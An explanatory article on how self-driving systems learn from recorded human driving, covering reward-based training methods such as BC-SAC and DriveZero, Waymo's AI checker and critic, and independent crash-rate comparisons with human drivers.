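The training recipe that KE:SAI published in November 2026 uses about 1,800 hours of real human driving, all from public datasets. In the first of its three stages, the network learns to find vehicles and the layout of the road. It imitates human drivers only in the second and third stages, which add the car's speed and the target points. The policy does not practise driving in any of the stages.

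KE:SAI uses flow matching, as π0 does for robot arms, so that the policy can choose one road at a fork instead of aiming between the two. The whole training run takes less than a day on eight graphics processors. In the AlpaSim simulator, the policy scored higher than Alpamayo 1, which had about 44 times as much training data. This suggests that the training method can matter more than the amount of data. But the comparison is KE:SAI's own, and the policy's training data included about seven hours of scenes prepared for AlpaSim.

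### The case for enormous logs

Companies that rely on recorded driving argue that no one can write rules for everything that happens on a road. Wayve, a London company, has raised $2.8 billion to develop driving software for carmakers. Wayve's vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, says in Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) that the safety logic of a pre-programmed system "becomes brittle" in situations that are hard to predict. He says human drivers stay safe because "they adapt conservatively when they do not know what comes next." Tesla moved to a similar approach a few years ago, with cameras as its only sensors.

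Wayve also says it has tested its system in hundreds of cities without first mapping them. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, expects to enter new markets quickly because engineers don't have to write code for local road quirks. Many of these quirks are customs that no traffic law covers, such as how far to edge out at a busy junction or what it means when another driver flashes her headlights. People learn these customs by driving among others, and a large enough log of recorded driving contains thousands of examples of each.

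Bojarski and colleagues, who built PilotNet at NVIDIA, likewise argued that rules for finding the edge of a road are hard to write when the road is covered in snow or has been patched many times. PilotNet learned from examples to find the edge in both cases. The team doubted that handwritten rules could ever match a learned system with enough data.

The argument is convincing for things people do often, but weaker for the unusual situations Badrinarayanan describes, because the recordings may contain nothing similar to imitate. People may well become cautious when they don't know what comes next, but a policy has to learn that caution from recordings in which the driver nearly always knew what was coming. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects systems like Wayve's to be faster to develop than traditional ones, but he would not call either kind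 safer.

### What even a million hours leave out

Near-crashes are rare in driving logs. Suppose a driver has one every 1,000 hours and it lasts five seconds. The 1,800 hours that KE:SAI used would then contain about two near-crashes, and a log of 80,000 hours would contain 80. In both logs, they would make up about 1.4 millionths of the recording. Ordinary training averages over all examples, so the larger log would not give near-crashes more influence on the policy.

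A large fleet has an advantage if its owner looks for the rare events. A million cars that each drove for an hour a day would record 1,000 near-crashes daily, and engineers could give these extra weight in training. They would also have to check what the drivers did, because cloning copies both the drivers who avoided a crash through skill and those who caused the danger.

A log also records only one future for each scene. If a driver waited at a roundabout for the third gap in the traffic, the log can't show whether the second would have been safe. Replaying the scene doesn't answer this, because the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the policy does. If the policy enters at the second gap, the next car may drive straight through the policy's car, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. Bansal and colleagues concluded that a car may need to practise situations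 such as merging in a simulator with realistic human traffic.

Finally, drivers have bad habits. Companies can hire professional drivers, as NVIDIA and Waymo did, but they then collect much less data than ordinary customers could provide. NVIDIA also stopped using its drivers' exact paths, which typically strayed about 20 centimetres from the middle of the lane and, together with the altered images, led to poor driving on the road. Human labellers marked the edges of the lane instead, and PilotNet learned to follow its centre. But this method also discards the deviations that drivers make for good reason, such as moving over to give a cyclist room.

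Driving logs contain both good manners and bad habits, with no labels to tell them apart. If nine out of ten drivers let a bus pull out, and nine out of ten roll slowly through a stop sign on an empty street, a cloned policy will probably do both.

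## What driving systems add to recorded driving

Driving logs don't mark which behaviour is good, so engineers write rewards that penalise crashes, let the car practise in simulators where its actions have consequences, and install checks that can override it.

### Adding a penalty for crashes

At Waymo, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined cloning with reinforcement learning. They took logs of more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco and split them into ten-second segments. Their method, BC-SAC, trains a policy π to maximise

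average of Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_t) + λ × average of log π(a | s)

The first part is the total reward, R, that the policy earns when it drives in a simulator, with later steps counting for less. The second part is the cloning formula applied to the recordings, and λ sets how much imitation matters. Both parts guide the policy in situations like those in the recordings, but in unfamiliar situations there is little to imitate, so the policy learns mainly from the reward.

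The reward covers only collisions and leaving the road. If the nearest vehicle is d metres away, the collision part is

min(d − 1, 0)

A car that passes a van with 60 centimetres to spare therefore scores −0.4 at that step, and one that keeps at least a metre away scores zero. The penalty for leaving the road similarly starts a metre before the edge and reaches its maximum of 2 points a metre beyond it. Lu and colleagues also tried simply deducting a point for each crash or departure from the road, but this led to more failures.

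A network trained on about 86,000 examples that people had labelled was used to find difficult segments by predicting whether one of Waymo's existing planners would crash or nearly crash in each segment. The table shows the percentage of test segments in which each policy hit something or left the road. All four policies trained on the hardest tenth of the data. The last column gives the distance each policy covered on the full test set, as a percentage of the human driver's.

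| Training method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Full test set | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 3.64 | 98.06 |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.45 | 96.57 |
| Reward alone | 4.33 | 4.11 | 5.60 | 71.05 |
| Cloning plus reward (BC-SAC) | 2.59 | 2.01 | 2.81 | 87.63 |

On the hardest 1% of test segments (about 1,200), the mixture failed in about 31, adversarial imitation (a relative of GAIL) in about 51 and cloning in about 69. The reward evidently helped in situations the logs covered least. On the full test set, however, the mixture did no better than adversarial imitation. It also covered about 12% less distance than the human drivers, which gave it fewer chances to hit anything. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the driving much less safe.

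The policy trained on reward alone swerved and accelerated abruptly. In one example, it slowed down in the middle of a junction and another car hit it from behind. Imitation added ordinary driving habits that the reward did not describe, including obeying traffic rules. But the policy trained on both imitation and reward didn't always follow those rules. In a sample of 40 failures by each method, seven of the combined policy's failures involved a bad merge or straying into the wrong lane, compared with none for adversarial imitation.

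The simulator partly caused another 15 of the mixture's 40 failures, because vehicles replaying their recorded movements drove into the car. Adversarial imitation had only six such failures. The mixture may therefore crash less often in real traffic, where other drivers can brake, than it did in this test.

### Choosing between proposed plans

Engineers can also have imitation models propose several plans and train another part of the system to choose among them. *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system at Nuro, a self-driving company. The system learns through reinforcement learning to estimate how well each plan will work out and its risk of problems such as hitting another car or the edge of the road. It discards plans whose risk is above a threshold and chooses from the rest. If every plan is too risky, it switches to a policy trained to minimise risk.

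In a public simulator, CIMRL crashed less often than the imitation model that supplied its plans, but left the road slightly more often. With Nuro's own data, adding plans from handwritten rules improved progress. A system that only chooses among proposed plans cannot take a good path that is missing from them, so the proposals need variety as well as quality.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues use the same idea for speed, scoring each possible speed for collisions, red lights and stop signs. If a car travelling at speed v has to stop at a line d metres ahead, it must brake at

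v² / 2d

A car travelling at 15 metres per second with 30 metres left to stop must brake at 3.75 metres per second squared. The training software gives a speed the highest score if the braking it requires would be comfortable, a lower score if it would be hard, and zero if it would be too hard for the car. This puts a traffic rule directly into the training, which Lu and colleagues' reward did not do.

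The system raised the driving scores of two older models by about 30 points in a closed-loop simulator, but slightly lowered a newer model's score. It also replaced each model's path planner, so the scoring alone may not account for the gains. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues describe the earlier evidence for adding safety criteria as mixed. One earlier system barely improved on imitation by adding them, and another got its best results from imitation alone.

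### Learning to drive without copying a driver

*DriveZero*, presented in September 2026 by a team at the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi, does not use human driving as a training target. It trains one driving policy by reward in simulation and a second to reproduce the first policy's driving from camera images.

The simulator starts from 922,703 scenes in nuPlan, a public dataset of real driving. In half of the simulated worlds, other vehicles replay their recorded movements, and in the rest they follow a simple rule for keeping their distance from the car in front. The simulator occasionally makes a vehicle ahead brake as hard as it can, because this rarely happens in the recorded data.

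The first policy, DriveRL, starts with random weights. It receives the exact positions of nearby road users, a map, the state of the traffic lights and one or two points it should reach. It drives for up to 22 seconds at a time in as many as 196,608 simulated worlds at once. Training took 2,400 rounds and 21 hours on 96 graphics processors, during which the policy drove for up to 2.9 million simulated hours.

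At each step, the reward is

h + (1 − e)(g + q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆ / 110)

h is the penalty for a crash or for leaving the road, and e is 1 if such an event ends the run and 0 otherwise. Reaching a goal earns g = 0.5 once. The six q's are scores from 0 to 1 for staying in lane, following its centre, keeping off the kerb, comfort, time to a possible collision and speed. Dividing by 110, the number of steps in a run, limits their total to one point. Because the scores are multiplied, five good scores can't make up for one bad one. Five perfect scores and one of 0.2 give 0.2, whereas their average would be 0.87.

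The second policy, DriveZero, has to work from four cameras. For each recorded set of images, DriveRL drives for four seconds from the same scene, and DriveZero learns to predict its path. This is still behaviour cloning, with a program as the demonstrator. DriveZero proposes 64 paths, and training adjusts only the one closest to DriveRL's, so DriveZero can learn distinct routes instead of averaging them. Another part of the network learns to score the proposals, and the car follows the highest-scoring one.

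The engineers can also give DriveRL a different goal, such as a left turn where the recorded driver went straight, so one scene yields several demonstrations.

### Did it beat human drivers?

*DriveZero* reports a score of 95.3 on NAVSIMv1, a test built from real recordings. The human drivers in those recordings scored 94.8. DriveZero matched the human score without extra simulated scenes and reached 95.3 when trained on 237,000 of them. The table shows where the points came from, with 100 as the best possible score.

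| What the test measures | Human drivers | DriveZero | With extra scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 100 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Staying on the road | 100 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Time to a possible collision | 100 | 96.0 | 97.3 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 93.1 | 92.5 |
| Total | 94.8 | 94.8 | 95.3 |

The human drivers lost points almost entirely on progress. DriveZero beat them by getting further along the route, but scored worse on all three safety-related measures. The Xiaomi team shows scenes in which a person hesitates or stays stopped although the road ahead is clear. Some of these drivers may have been slow and others may have been waiting for something the recording doesn't show, but they would lose points either way.

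The part of DriveZero that ranks paths was also trained on the six components of the test's score, which the human drivers were not trying to maximise. The result therefore shows that DriveZero is very good at this test, but does not show that it is safer than a person.

In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, the version with extra scenes completed 54.5% of the route on average. That was the best result among the systems compared, and the Xiaomi team had not trained the policy for this simulator. Although it scored above human drivers in another test, a policy that completes little more than half of its route is not ready to replace them.

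Human driving also remains in the system. The logs supply the streets, the traffic and the training goals, which are positions that the recorded driver reached later. Engineers wrote the reward, so they decided what counts as good driving, such as staying in lane. DriveRL learned by trial and error how to satisfy that reward.

Another comparison suggests that the method works because engineers can use DriveRL to generate more demonstrations. A smaller version of DriveZero scored 93.92 when trained on human paths and 93.61 when trained on DriveRL's paths, so DriveRL was no better as a demonstrator for the same scenes. The score rose to 94.41 only after the engineers added DriveRL's demonstrations for different goals.

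Xiaomi has also put DriveRL on a small fleet of real vehicles, where other software detects the traffic and supplies the map. For this version, the engineers let the policy control some of the other cars in training, because cars that replay a log or follow a simple rule don't respond as real drivers do. They report a demonstration on a crowded city road but no crash rate.

### Waymo's checks and simulations

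Waymo runs a much larger service, and its current design relies on several safeguards besides training. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues against letting one network turn raw camera images directly into steering commands, because it is hard to tell how such a network makes its decisions. In Waymo's cars, a separate system checks every path the driving software proposes and can block one that breaks a physical limit or traffic law, or that risks a collision.

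Waymo says that this checker is also based on AI, so it is more than a list of handwritten rules. That should help it judge complicated scenes, but it may also make some of the same mistakes as the driver. Suppose the driver proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 junctions and the checker misses one dangerous path in 100. If their mistakes are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in a million junctions. If the checker instead misses half of the dangerous paths, because both misread the same unusual object, one gets through every 20,000 junctions.

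Waymo also uses an AI "critic" to find bad driving in millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles, more than people could watch. The critic looks for unsafe or illegal driving, as well as harsh braking and jerky turns. Engineers can then concentrate on the hardest cases and use the findings to retrain the driving system. The critic can still miss a kind of mistake that nobody trained it to recognise.

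In Waymo's simulator, if a vehicle cuts across three lanes of a motorway and the Waymo car swerves, the surrounding traffic reacts to the swerve. The company can test the same emergency repeatedly and use it for reinforcement learning, without waiting for it to happen on the road. But these tests are only as realistic as the simulated drivers. A policy trained with unusually polite ones might learn to pull out in front of real drivers who won't brake.

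Unlike human drivers, the cars combine cameras with radar and lidar and carry detailed maps, which help when visibility is poor. Waymo uses the maps as another input so the onboard computer can focus on what has changed, such as a temporary stop sign.

### Reasoning in words

A police officer directing traffic at a crash may wave a car through a red light. Driving logs contain few such scenes, but a model trained on text and pictures has probably learned what the officer's gestures mean. Waymo uses a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini to give its driving software hints in these situations. The model is too slow to steer a car that may travel 15 metres in a second, and it doesn't estimate positions accurately enough, so faster software stays in control.

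NVIDIA's Alpamayo models also reason in language, and produce an explanation along with the path. An explanation such as "slow down because the van may hide a pedestrian" could help engineers find out why the car braked, but only if the path depends on the explanation. This can't be assumed, since correct advice helped Park and colleagues' robot arms hardly more than the opposite advice did. Engineers could test a driving model in the same way, by changing the stated reason and checking whether the car's path changes.

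### What the crash records show

Waymo's service has a good safety record. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven without a person behind the wheel. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars had 79% fewer injury crashes over that distance than human drivers would have had.

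The best independent check so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. The preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same areas. Robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial bumps, while people often don't report real crashes, so the researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. At least two of the three had to agree.

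By this standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 200. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%, allowing only for chance. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Injury crashes were 81% less common overall.

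Waymo's newer figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo raised the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

The choice of comparison matters more in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes but the IIHS found 35% fewer crashes that people would normally report. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash. Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of the city where its cars drive most. This is sensible because some streets are more dangerous than others, but it makes Waymo's exact percentage depend on a model as well as on crash counts.

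All three comparisons support the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the places studied. They don't show the same for other companies. Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because those companies don't publish enough information about how far their cars drive.

### Who or what deserves the credit

A low crash rate can't show how well imitation works, because a Waymo car differs from a human driver in other ways. It never gets drunk or sleepy, and its sensors cover more than a person's eyes do. The IIHS study found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Constant attention may explain much of that difference, whether the car learned to brake from recordings or a reward, or was programmed with a rule.

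The record can't prove the value of the additions either. To measure what the checking system contributes, Waymo would have to compare the same cars with and without it on the same streets. Doing this with passengers would be irresponsible, but the company could do it in simulation and publish the results. Its account of the design includes no such figures. Lu and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they added a reward to cloning, but they tested an experimental policy in 2022, not the complete system that carries passengers today.

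Even a detailed comparison might not settle how much credit each part deserves. Suppose imitation alone prevents 60% of crashes, the checker alone prevents 50%, and the two together prevent 80%. If engineers consider imitation first, they credit the checker with preventing only the additional 20%. If they consider the checker first, they credit it with the full 50% and imitation with the remaining 30%.

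### Schools and school buses

Early in 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and Teoh and colleagues report that the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) mentions the crash when discussing collisions in which driverless cars were at fault. An ongoing investigation doesn't establish which part of the system failed, or whether a careful human driver could have stopped in time.

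Streetsblog also reports that Waymo's cars have passed school buses and blocked emergency vehicles. A school bus that has stopped to let children off is a difficult case for imitation, because drivers normally go round a stopped vehicle if there is room, so most examples in a driving log would favour passing. But American drivers generally have to wait when the bus's red lights are flashing, because a child may be about to cross. A reward for avoiding collisions wouldn't teach this rule unless the simulator included the child. A checker could enforce the rule directly, but it would need to recognise the bus and its signals.

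The crash comparisons include such mistakes only when they lead to a crash. If a car illegally passes a school bus a hundred times and no child steps out, its crash rate stays the same.
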